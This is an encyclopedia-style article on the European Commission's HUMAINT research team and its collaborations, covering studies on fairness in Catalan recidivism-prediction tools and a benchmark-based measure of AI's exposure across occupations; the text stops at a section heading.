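# HUMAINT's research with Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Valencia and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

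## How HUMAINT began and drew in outside researchers, 2017 to 2020

HUMAINT, short for "Human behaviour and machine intelligence", is a research team at the European Commission that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people. The team is part of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and is based at the JRC's site in Seville. It began in 2017 as a three-year project under Emilia Gómez, a computer scientist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona. University researchers co-wrote much of its early work, among them Carlos Castillo's group at UPF, José Hernández-Orallo's group at Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), and members of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

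The JRC supplies the Commission with scientific evidence for its policies. It has its headquarters in Brussels and research sites in Geel, Ispra, Karlsruhe, Petten and Seville (Triollet and McCafferty, 2019); most of its money comes from the EU's research and innovation budget. Its findings do not bind the Commission. A JRC workshop report edited by Nativi carries a notice that the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission".

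The three-year project has since become a permanent part of the JRC. According to Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, a Commission page last updated in March 2026, the team supports the EU's push for wider use of AI while giving priority to citizens' safety and fundamental rights. It studies recommender systems, face processing, chatbots and automated driving. It assesses the risks of these systems, develops ways to check them for transparency, fairness and human oversight, and looks at longer-term effects on children and mental health. An event notice from AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI in Europe, shows that Gómez still led the team in December 2025. The team also gives technical support for two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, according to TEDAI's speaker profile *Emilia Gomez*.

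### A project with outsiders in its design

HUMAINT started inside the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* explains that the JRC set up the centre to strengthen its ability to deal with new problems where science meets policy. The project's task was to understand how machine learning might affect human behaviour and the welfare of society. When the university announced the project, Gómez was still recruiting postdoctoral researchers. Knowledge4Policy describes the original project as one that brought JRC and external researchers together.

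The worry behind HUMAINT was that software can steer people's decisions and intrude on their privacy, even as it helps them think by finding patterns in data that nobody could find unaided. Gómez later broke the subject into questions for policy makers: how AI changes human decisions, such as a court's assessment of whether an offender will reoffend; how social robots affect children's development; how AI will alter jobs; what harmful uses medical AI might have; and how recommender systems shape opinion and culture. No single discipline covers all these questions, which is a large part of why the small team in Seville needed partners.

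Gómez was affiliated with both the JRC and UPF. AI Watch's *HUMAINT Winter School* gives her affiliation as "JRC and Universitat Pompeu Fabra" for events in 2019 and 2020, and the TEDAI profile still lists her as a guest professor at UPF. This makes the tie with UPF hard to classify, because a paper by Gómez and a UPF colleague is a collaboration both between two institutions and between two people from the same university. The Spanish press added to the confusion. One headline, which the university reproduced on its own page, said the Commission had commissioned a study from UPF, but the university's text describes a JRC project, carried out at a JRC site and led by a UPF researcher.

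Castillo was involved almost from the start. On 9 November 2017 Gómez introduced HUMAINT at an open debate at UPF, timed to coincide with World Science Day for Peace and Development. Castillo spoke on algorithmic bias, Vladimir Estivill on ethical decisions in robots and Xavier Serra on cultural bias in computational models. It was a lunchtime event about research at Gómez's own department, so it is better evidence of how she and Castillo came to share a subject than of any arrangement between UPF and the JRC.

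| Institution | Main people | Field | Kind of tie with HUMAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Barcelona | Carlos Castillo | Bias and fairness in algorithms | Joint papers; shared events; Gómez's double affiliation |
| Universitat Politècnica de València | José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed | Measuring what AI systems can do | Joint papers; shared events; Martínez-Plumed's work in both places |
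| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin | Large-scale risks, including those from AI | Joint papers, from 2019 |

Hernández-Orallo's field needs one definition. A benchmark is a standard test on which AI systems are scored and compared.

Cambridge has two centres that outsiders easily confuse. CSER studies dangers that could end or cripple human civilisation, including AI, while the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature and consequences of AI. They share staff and projects but are separate bodies. The Cambridge researchers involved in HUMAINT's early events were affiliated with CFI or other parts of the university. Hernández-Orallo held a CFI affiliation alongside his Valencia chair, and Karina Vold, a philosopher who contributed to the first workshop's proceedings, was at CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin, of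 CSER, became involved later through papers on AI safety.

### The Barcelona workshop of March 2018

HUMAINT held its first workshop at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) on 5 and 6 March 2018. UPF's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC* lists three aims for it. The participants were to draw up a research roadmap covering human and machine intelligence, the effects of algorithms on thinking and decisions, and the need for evaluation and regulation. They were also to "build a community of researchers for the HUMAINT project to collaborate with", and to find out who outside the JRC wanted to work with it.

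*European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018), written by UnBias, a research project that took part, also describes a meeting of experts from several disciplines who were to help focus HUMAINT's programme for the next three years and form the core of a global community around it. On 9 March the Commission's ethics advisers published a statement on AI and robotics, and a call went out for members of a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had promised a European approach to AI for the first half of 2018, so HUMAINT, as a research project with a policy brief, had a ready audience.

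The host university was heavily represented. Besides Gómez, UPF names eight members of her department who took part, including Castillo. Their specialities ranged from computational neuroscience to medical technology. Three former members of the department came from the music service Pandora, the data arm of the bank BBVA, and Telefónica.

The evidence for Valencia and Cambridge is the title page of the proceedings. *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018) is a working paper that presents the outcome of the workshop. Its 26 authors include Hernández-Orallo, Vold and seven of the eight UPF department members, which makes it the earliest publication to join HUMAINT's staff with Castillo, Hernández-Orallo and a Cambridge researcher. However, co-authoring the results of a two-day meeting does not necessarily mean that these people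 did any research together, and Vold's name links the paper to CFI, not to CSER.

Contact with Valencia continued in 2018, when Martínez-Plumed gave an invited talk to the HUMAINT project titled "AI footprints", according to the talks page of DMIP, Hernández-Orallo's research group. Hernández-Orallo, meanwhile, was often in Cambridge, where he gave talks at the business school, at Clare Hall and at a conference on varieties of minds. He therefore had working contacts in both Seville and Cambridge before he produced a joint study on AI safety or jobs with researchers in either place.

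### Two winter schools in Seville

HUMAINT ran its first winter school in Seville from 4 to 8 February 2019. Gómez and Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI, were the academic coordinators. Dignum was at Delft when the planning began and had moved to Umeå in Sweden by a later call for participants. Three HUMAINT researchers, Songül Tolan, Marius Miron and Vicky Charisi, sat on the local committee with Paula Galnares.

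Dignum (2018), in *HUMAINT Winter school on AI*, planned a week that began with a two-day introduction for policy makers, journalists and developers and continued with a research course for doctoral students and postdocs. The researchers would hear lectures on algorithms, evaluation and design, then on values and standards, then on the effects of AI on behaviour, work and the arts. Between lectures they would work in teams on a project, which they would present on the Friday. Attendance was free, and HUMAINT offered some participants financial support. Dignum planned for about 25 people in each group, but the later call, preserved in CoMSES Net's *HUMAINT Winter School*, had room for around 40 in the introduction and 30 in the research course.

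Hernández-Orallo headed the list of announced faculty, with both his affiliations, UPV and CFI. Two others were from Cambridge: Christopher Markou of the law faculty and Jonnie Penn of Pembroke College. The list does not mention CSER. The other four were Ansgar Koene of Nottingham, Ramón López de Mántaras of the Spanish National Research Council, Nuria Oliver of Vodafone and Frank Dignum of Utrecht. Four of the seven (Hernández-Orallo, Koene, López de Mántaras and Oliver) also co-wrote the workshop proceedings, so Gómez was already drawing teachers from the community she had set out to build in Barcelona. Dignum circulated the list seven months ahead, so it shows who had agreed to come, not necessarily who taught.

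The second school, in January 2020, narrowed the subject to fairness, accountability and transparency. Dignum and Gómez coordinated it again. It took place in Seville a week before ACM FAT*, the main academic conference on those topics, according to Path2Integrity's *2nd #HUMAINT Winter school on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Northumbria University's *Considering the 'FAT' implications of the use of machine learning* (2020) dates one of the school's talks, on the use of machine learning in police decisions, to 24 January. The conference opened in Barcelona on 27 January, and ACM FAT*'s *2020 program* (2020) lists Castillo as general co-chair.

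AI Watch has kept the slides of the second school, which give a better idea of who taught. Besides the two coordinators, the speakers were Andreas Theodorou, Paul Desruelle, Manuel Gómez, Cosmina Dorobantu, Gina Neff and Marion Oswald. Castillo and Hernández-Orallo are not listed, but Emilia Gómez presented some of their research in her lecture and credited both men on the opening slide.

### The network as Gómez described it

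The project published its own account, the JRC report *HUMAINT*, in January 2021. In it, Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021) call the research interdisciplinary, reproducible and collaborative, and say that it took place within "networks and partnerships with different research institutions". Martínez-Plumed is one of the report's seven authors. The abstract does not name the institutions, but Gómez had named them in the 2020 lecture.

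In *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour*, Gómez (2020) counted eight associated external fellows and listed the universities of Cambridge and Seville, Pablo de Olavide University and UPV as part of HUMAINT's research community. The list also included the Honda Research Institute, a Japanese research agency and an EU project on music archives. Being listed does not imply a contract. The slide names the University of Cambridge but no centre within it, so it is unclear whether Gómez meant CSER, CFI or both. UPF is missing, perhaps because its researchers hardly counted as external to a project that one of their colleagues led.

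Gómez presented divinAI as a collaborative project of UPF and the JRC that measures how diverse AI conferences are by gender, geographical origin and the balance of academia and industry. The method comes from ecology. The Shannon index adds up −*p* ln *p* over all the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the participants, and it rises with both the number of groups and the evenness of the split. Pielou's index divides the Shannon index by its largest possible value, so a perfectly even conference scores 1 and a 90/10 split between two groups scores about 0.47. The project planned a public working session at UPF on 31 January 2020, the day after ACM FAT* closed in the same city.

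Music research also linked HUMAINT to UPF. Lorenzo Porcaro, a doctoral student at UPF, and Gómez had compared four collections of playlists. They found that radio playlists were more varied than those listeners made for themselves, judging by the songs' tags, and that the collections leaned towards Western music. This work grew out of Gómez's older field and did not involve Castillo, so the UPF connection extended beyond his group.

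Each of the other lines of research in the lecture had its own outside partner. Researchers from Pablo de Olavide University worked with Charisi and Gómez on a study of 20 children who solved puzzles with a robot. Emilio Gómez-González of the University of Seville led a review of AI in medicine. Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed worked with JRC economists on AI's impact on jobs, and Castillo worked with Tolan, Miron and Gómez on predicting which young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend.

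Gómez also classified each of these collaborations, using categories from the social scientists Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys. The jobs study was a synthesis, which combined economics and computer science in one mathematical model. She put research on fair machine learning in a more combative category, where a new field forms by criticising the disciplines it came from. She told the students that any kind of cooperation takes effort, because the partners must first agree on vocabulary, methods and what counts as good work.

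## Predicting reoffending in Catalonia with Castillo's group, from 2018

HUMAINT and Castillo's group worked together mainly on tools that predict who will reoffend. Tolan's 2018 working paper on fairness in automated decisions provided a basis for this work. Tolan then worked with Miron, Gómez and Castillo on young offenders, and later with Castillo's group on adult prisoners. At the time, most research on such tools came from the United States, where the news organisation ProPublica had accused a proprietary system called COMPAS of racial bias in 2016.

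### SAVRY and the Catalan records

SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth, is a checklist that professionals use to judge how likely a young offender is to commit further violence. The professional scores 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high. For the factor "history of violence", no earlier violent act counts as low, one or two as moderate, and three or more as high. Other factors concern character and surroundings, such as low empathy or delinquent friends. The professional also marks six protective factors, such as a positive attitude, as present or absent. The risk factors add up to a total score, but the professional decides the final rating of low, moderate or high.

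*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) compared this procedure with machine learning. The Catalan government's Centre for Legal Studies and Specialised Training supplied records of all 4,753 young people who finished a sentence in the region's juvenile justice system in 2010. They had committed their offences between the ages of 12 and 17, and the records showed who had reoffended by the end of 2015. The comparison covers only the 855 whom professionals had assessed with SAVRY, of whom 321 reoffended. The 855 were on average more violent than the rest. SAVRY was also at a slight disadvantage, because it is meant to predict violence and the study counted any new crime.

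The team tried seven standard machine-learning methods, ranging from logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight and adds them up, to a small neural network. They trained each method on the SAVRY ratings alone, on the offenders' demographic details and criminal history alone, and on both together. They trained the models on nine tenths of the cases and tested them on the remaining tenth, rotating so that each tenth was used once for testing, and repeated this 50 times with different random splits.

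Tolan and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The AUC was 0.64 for SAVRY's total score, 0.66 for the professionals' final rating and 0.71 for the best model.

Most of that lead came from the extra information. Logistic regression scored 0.66 with the SAVRY ratings alone, no better than the professionals, but 0.70 with only demographic details and criminal history. A court could therefore get slightly better predictions from facts already in the file, without a laborious assessment. But those facts include sex and nationality, and they made the predictions less fair.

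### Who bore the errors

Group fairness requires a tool's scores or error rates to be comparable across groups. Tolan and colleagues looked mainly at the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high risk, and the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom it rated low risk. They divided each group's rate by that of a reference group, so that 1 meant parity, and treated anything between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. That range comes from American practice and has no legal force in Catalonia.

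The machine learning models wrongly rated foreigners who did not reoffend as high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards who did not reoffend. They also made this mistake more often with men than with women. SAVRY's total was roughly even between foreigners and Spaniards, although both the total and the professionals' ratings overstated the risk for young people of Maghrebi (north-west African) origin. The groups were small, with about 330 foreigners in the sample, fewer than 180 of whom had not reoffended.

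SAVRY did better because the differences between foreigners and Spaniards on its items partly cancel out. Foreigners scored higher on disrupted care in childhood and on delinquent friends, while Spaniards scored higher on attention deficit and poor control of anger. Foreigners' total scores averaged only about one point more, on a scale that runs to 48. Training did not require the models to weight the items evenly, and when their inputs included nationality and sex, they relied heavily on both.

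Deleting those two facts would not have solved the problem, because other facts in the file correlate with them. Models that used only SAVRY ratings had no information on nationality but still produced too many false alarms for Maghrebi youths.

### Why unequal reoffending rates cause trouble

In the sample, 46% of foreigners reoffended but only 32% of Spaniards. The gap between men and women was wider, at 40% against 20%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why such differences make it impossible to equalise every measure of fairness at once. For any group,

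FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is the number of these false alarms divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend.

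Suppose, for example, that a tool works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| Illustration | Group A (*p* = 0.3) | Group B (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 300 | 500 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 180 | 300 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 300 | 500 |
| False alarms | 120 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | about 17% | 40% |

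People rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who do not reoffend, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk. To equalise these false positive rates, the designer would have to let one of the other two measures differ between the groups. All three could be equal only if both groups reoffended at the same rate or the tool predicted perfectly.

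The Catalan base rates produce a similar gap. If PPV and FNR were the same for foreigners and Spaniards, the formula would give foreigners a false positive rate 1.8 times that of Spaniards, whatever those two values were. The real models did not meet that condition, so the calculation does not fully explain the disparity that Tolan and colleagues measured, but it shows that different base rates alone can create one of that size.

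The base rates are open to doubt because the study counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them again. If the police watch foreigners more closely, foreigners will seem to reoffend more than they do, and a model trained on the records will learn the inflated rate.

### Two attempts to correct the data

*Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) used the same 855 cases to test two explanations for the unfairness: the difference in base rates, and the models' use of sex, nationality and facts correlated with them. For each explanation, the team removed the suspected cause from the data and checked whether the disparity shrank. They meant these methods to diagnose the unfairness and did not recommend either for correcting it.

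The researchers equalised base rates by repeating selected cases in the training data until both groups had the same rate of reoffending. They used "learning fair representations", a technique that Zemel and colleagues published in 2013, to remove the influence of sex or nationality. It re-encodes each person's record so that a model can no longer predict the person's group from it.

Both methods narrowed the gaps, so both explanations were partly right. Equalising the base rates lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on average. Re-encoding the records, the more thorough correction, lowered it by about 0.06, to around 0.65. SAVRY and the professionals had achieved about the same without machine learning, so re-encoding removed nearly all of the models' advantage in accuracy on this dataset.

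Neither method guaranteed a fair result, for several reasons:

- **Small groups.** The sample had only 108 women. Some corrections overshot, so that models which had been too harsh on men became too harsh on women.
- **Subgroups.** Balancing foreigners as a whole against Spaniards still left Maghrebi youths worse off, while one model became too lenient towards Latin Americans.
- **Levelling down.** Part of the improvement came from more mistakes about the group that had been better off. More Spaniards who did not reoffend got high-risk ratings, which is hard to call progress.
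- **Other causes.** When the models used only SAVRY ratings, equal base rates made little difference, so some of the unfairness came from the way the models combined the ratings.

Miron and colleagues also checked which factors most influenced the models' predictions. Without correction, the top ten were nearly all things an offender cannot change, such as sex, nationality, age at the time of the offence and earlier crimes. After re-encoding, the models relied on attitudes, family relations and other factors that treatment might improve. This matters in juvenile justice, which aims to reintegrate offenders, because a young person can do nothing to lower a rating that depends on nationality and past crimes.

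### RisCanvi and the people who use it

The later studies moved from young offenders to adults and from SAVRY to RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons. Trained staff interview each prisoner, normally every six months. A 10-item version screens for risk, and the full 43-item version follows if the screening shows a high risk or the prisoner's situation has changed. The tool estimates the risk of self-harm, violence in prison, breach of prison leave, violent reoffending and reoffending in general. A team of professionals makes the final decision.

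Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, studied whether such a tool helps people predict better. Tolan was one of the five authors. An earlier version with the same title (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) had 393 lay participants and 54 students and professionals. The journal version added another round with each group, bringing the totals to 541 and 68.

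Each participant read descriptions of 11 released prisoners and estimated the risk that each would return to prison for a new violent crime within two years. The team had blended the records of similar prisoners so that no description matched a real person. Control groups made one estimate per case. The other groups made an estimate, saw an algorithm's prediction, and could then revise their answer. The algorithm was a logistic regression built on RisCanvi's items, and its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for RisCanvi itself. Some participants worked with percentages, and others with a score from 0 to 10 that ranked the prisoner against other cases.

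| Participants | People | AUC with percentages, before and after advice | AUC with 0–10 score, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, second round | 146 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Lay people, third round | 148 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Data science students | 14 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Data science professionals | 11 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 25 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
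| Justice professionals, second group | 14 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

Almost every group improved after seeing the prediction, and the justice professionals who worked with percentages improved the most. Specialists in criminology and justice revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for lay people and 13% for data scientists. Portela and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use lay volunteers in place of professionals when testing such tools.

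The benefit of the advice is less certain than it looks in the table. Lay people in the control groups, who never saw a prediction, scored 0.65, almost as high as those who had help. The authors suspect that participants who expected advice put less effort into their first estimates. Few of the differences between advised groups and control groups were statistically significant. Everyone judged the same 11 people, only three of whom had reoffended, so each AUC depends on how participants ranked 24 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender.

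The team then held discussions with 13 of the students and professionals. Some justice staff admitted that they adjust RisCanvi's items against each other until the total matches the risk they already had in mind. If this is common, the score partly reflects the professional's opinion and is a less independent check than it seems. Psychologists feared that judges would disregard a written report in favour of the score. Nobody in the justice service wanted a fully automatic system, but they thought the algorithm could help train new staff and double-check hard cases.

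EU data protection law also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, as Portela and colleagues note. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the European Parliament approved in 2024, treats criminal risk assessment as a high-risk use that needs strict human oversight. Miron and colleagues anticipated this classification in 2020, when they pointed out that predicting reoffending met both tests in the Commission's White Paper on AI, because it belongs to a sensitive sector and seriously affects people's rights. The focus groups suggest that oversight will not be simple in practice, since the same professionals supply the tool's inputs and check its output.

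### Does early release reduce reoffending?

A judge can use a prediction to identify who is likely to reoffend, but needs other evidence to know what would make reoffending less likely. *Effect of conditional release on violent and general recidivism* (Karimi-Haghighi, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) examined whether conditional release reduces reoffending. Under conditional release, a prisoner leaves prison before the end of the sentence, usually after serving three quarters of it. The judge may impose conditions such as drug treatment, and probation officers supervise and help the person released.

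The data covered 22,726 people who left 87 Catalan prison centres between 2010 and 2016. After discarding incomplete records, the team analysed 12,250 releases, a third of them conditional. Within five years, 6% of those released early returned to prison, against 23% of those who served their full sentence. This comparison is misleading because judges choose low-risk prisoners for early release.

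To correct for that choice, the team built one model of each prisoner's chance of early release and another of their chance of returning to prison. They gave more weight to people whose release was unexpected, such as those who left early despite poor odds, because this makes the two groups more comparable. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided no unrecorded factor influenced both the judge's decision and the prisoner's later conduct. Nobody can test that condition, and although the team's model predicted judges' decisions very well, this does not rule out a hidden factor.

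The estimates come from releases in 2015 and 2016, which were not in the models' training data. Early release lowered men's chance of returning to prison within five years by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 9). For women the reduction was 12 points (5 to 18), but there were only 310 women. The evidence on violent crime was weaker, with intervals that excluded zero only at three years after release for men and only at five years for women.

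Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues also compared men by their RisCanvi rating for violent reoffending. Early release cut violent reoffending within five years by about 5 percentage points among medium-risk men, but had no clear effect among low-risk men. They concluded that Catalonia should consider early release for some higher-risk prisoners, not only for the safest. Their figures support this for medium-risk men but not for the 346 high-risk men, for whom the estimate was an increase in violent reoffending, with an interval from a 6-point fall to a 12-point rise.

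Both RisCanvi studies counted only returns to prison, so they missed crimes that went unreported or led to a lighter punishment. All the results come from one region with its own courts and prisons, so they may not hold elsewhere.

### Money, data and staff

The JRC funded the 2020 juvenile study under a grant labelled HUMAINT. HUMAINT also partly supported the user study through a contract with the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, and the EU project SoBigData++ provided further funding. HUMAINT's funding is stronger evidence of an institutional tie than shared authorship. UPF obtained the prison records used for the user study's algorithm under a separate agreement with Catalonia's Department of Justice, which barred the sharing of personal data.

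Tolan and Miron of the JRC, Castillo of UPF, and Gómez, who had posts at both, wrote both juvenile studies. Tolan was the only JRC author on the later RisCanvi studies, where Castillo worked with Manuel Portela and Marzieh Karimi-Haghighi of UPF and, on the user study, with Antonio Andrés Pueyo of the University of Barcelona. Tolan left the JRC for Germany's labour ministry in October 2022, before either RisCanvi study appeared in a journal.

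## Measuring AI abilities and their bearing on jobs with Valencia, from 2019

HUMAINT and researchers at UPV studied which occupations AI research is most likely to affect. The method came from José Hernández-Orallo, who argues that researchers should describe an AI system by its general abilities, such as planning or understanding language, rather than by the individual tasks it can perform. No job consists of playing Go, but playing it well requires memory, learning and planning, which many jobs also require.

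Tolan, Gómez, Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, and two JRC labour market specialists, Annarosa Pesole and Enrique Fernández-Macías, presented a first version of the paper at a workshop in Turin in May 2019, according to Martínez-Plumed's *Publications*. The same six published it as a JRC working paper and a conference paper in 2020, then as a journal article in June 2021.

### One researcher, two institutions

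UPV's undated biography, *Fernando Martínez Plumed*, describes him as a JRC project officer who also belonged to UPV's institute for AI research. Gómez listed him under the JRC in her January 2020 lecture, and the June 2021 article still gives the JRC as his affiliation. He has since become an associate professor in Valencia, according to the OECD's *Fernando Martínez-Plumed*.

Counting affiliations can mislead as a measure of the collaboration because Martínez-Plumed had posts at both the JRC and UPV. The working paper *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020) lists five of its six authors under the JRC and only Hernández-Orallo under UPV. The conference paper *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) has the same six authors and framework but lists Martínez-Plumed under UPV, so the split is four to two.

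The Commission also paid for part of the work. UPV's repository record for *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* lists the European Commission as a funder under contract CT-EX2018D335821-101. According to the paper's acknowledgements, this was a HUMAINT contract that supported Martínez-Plumed. This is firm evidence that HUMAINT funded a Valencia researcher, but not that it had an agreement with Hernández-Orallo's group as a whole. The paper's other funders included the Spanish and Valencian governments, UPV itself and, for Hernández-Orallo, the Future of Life Institute.

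### Tasks, abilities and benchmarks

The journal version, *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), links 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 benchmarks.

The tasks, which range from lifting people to negotiating, come from two surveys of workers, the European Working Conditions Survey and the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, and from O*NET, an American database of occupations. In the surveys, workers report how often they do something, while O*NET rates how much a job requires it. The team converted all the answers and ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each of 119 occupations. Because O*NET covers only the United States, the scores cannot reflect how the same job differs between countries.

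Hernández-Orallo and Vold had drawn up the list of abilities by merging categories from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| People | Communication; emotion and self-control; mind modelling and social interaction; metacognition (judging one's own abilities and limits) |
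| Ideas | Comprehension and expression; planning; memory; attention and search; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning |
| Things | Sensorimotor interaction; navigation; visual processing; auditory processing |

Seven researchers from sociology, cognitive psychology, computer science and economics linked the tasks to the abilities. Six of them judged each task, marking an ability only if nobody could do the task without it. After a first round, the group discussed the results and repeated the exercise, which raised average agreement from 81% to 88%. A link counted if at least two annotators marked it. For example, all six agreed that writing letters or e-mails requires both comprehension and communication. For calculating prices, all six marked quantitative reasoning and one also marked memory, so only quantitative reasoning counted.

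A group of AI researchers then linked the abilities to the benchmarks under the same strict rule. The benchmarks cover fields such as image recognition, translation, game playing and robot navigation.

### Measuring research intensity

Tolan and colleagues measured research intensity, meaning how much activity a benchmark attracts. They did not use AI systems' scores on these benchmarks, because scores in a video game and in translation have no common scale. For each benchmark they counted the documents that mentioned it in AITopics, an archive of news, blogs and research papers kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They expressed each year's counts as shares of that year's total.

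An ability's research intensity is the sum of the intensities of all the benchmarks that require it, rescaled so that the 14 abilities' intensities add up to 1. The journal article's equation for this step includes only the links between benchmarks and abilities, but the conference paper also gives the weighting by document counts. The journal article's results use the intensities for 2018.

The counts look unreliable for some benchmarks. DRIVE, a collection of retinal images, has an average intensity of 0.050, compared with 0.029 for ImageNet, the image recognition test that helped to launch modern deep learning. STARE, another collection of retinal images, has 0.0004. The search probably also found documents containing the ordinary word "drive". Go has the highest intensity, at 0.17, which may be inflated for the same reason.

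Tolan and colleagues compared their counts with search volumes from Google Trends and found a rank correlation of 0.43, or 0.68 after they left out benchmarks that almost nobody searched for. This offers some support for the counts, but common words are also popular in web searches, so the comparison might miss errors caused by common words.

### From an office clerk's tasks to a score

To score an occupation, the team first worked out how much it relies on each ability. They gave every ability the intensity of the tasks that require it. They then averaged these values within 14 groups of similar tasks, such as literacy, selling or dexterity, so that a kind of work would not count for more just because the surveys asked more questions about it. If *s*ⱼ is the total for ability *j* across the groups, the rest of the calculation is

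*w*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ / (*s*₁ + … + *s*₁₄)

score = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + … + *w*₁₄ × *a*₁₄

Here *w*ⱼ is the ability's weight in the occupation and *a*ⱼ is its research intensity.

An imaginary clerk only writes e-mails, with an intensity of 0.8, and calculates prices, with an intensity of 0.4. Writing e-mails contributes 0.8 to comprehension and 0.8 to communication, and calculating prices contributes 0.4 to quantitative reasoning. Dividing each contribution by the total of 2 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the research intensities of the three abilities were 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, the clerk's score would be 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.10.

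Dividing by the total lowers the score of jobs that combine many abilities. Tolan and colleagues compare a surgeon with someone who screens offensive images online. Both rely on visual processing, but the surgeon also needs skilled movement, so progress in computer vision alone should affect the surgeon less.

Real office clerks have many more tasks. They rely heavily on communication, comprehension and other abilities for handling ideas, but relatively little on emotional control and social interaction. According to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, the benchmarks most relevant to clerks test data extraction, question answering, the handling of narratives and social interaction. Clerks rank 25th of the 119 occupations because AI researchers work intensively on several of these abilities.

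### Doctors and teachers above cleaners and waiters

The published scores are percentiles, so a score of 0.80 means that an occupation ranks at or above 80% of the list, not that AI can do 80% of the job. To test how much the ranking depended on the annotators, the team recalculated it with the annotations shifted down and up by one standard deviation, which produced fewer or more links between tasks and abilities.

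| Occupation | Score | With fewer links | With more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| General office clerks | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Locomotive drivers and related workers | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Medical doctors | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Primary and early childhood teachers | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Retail and wholesale managers | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
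| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Domestic, hotel and office cleaners | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Doctors and teachers stand out because earlier waves of automation had affected them less than other workers. According to some studies, computers had mainly replaced middle-skill work and pushed people towards better- or worse-paid jobs. In the new ranking, exposure tends to rise with wages. The scores for doctors, teachers and cleaners hardly depend on the annotations, but those for locomotive drivers and retail managers vary so much with them that they are of little use.

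Most of the exposure comes through abilities for handling ideas, especially comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation. Many jobs also need abilities for dealing with people, but there was almost no AI research on social interaction and metacognition. Tolan and colleagues suggest that wages could therefore rise for workers who are good at both, if AI makes the analytical part of their work cheaper and demand for it grows.

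Visual processing attracted much research but contributed little to any job's score, partly because of the method. Under the strict rule, reading a manual does not require sight, because a blind person can read it in Braille. The task list also had no separate entries for navigation or for processing sights and sounds, which were added to the JRC's classification of tasks only later. This gap may partly explain the low score for truck drivers. An earlier American study by Edward Felten and colleagues, which relied more on perception benchmarks, gave drivers a much higher score.

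### Reading the links backwards

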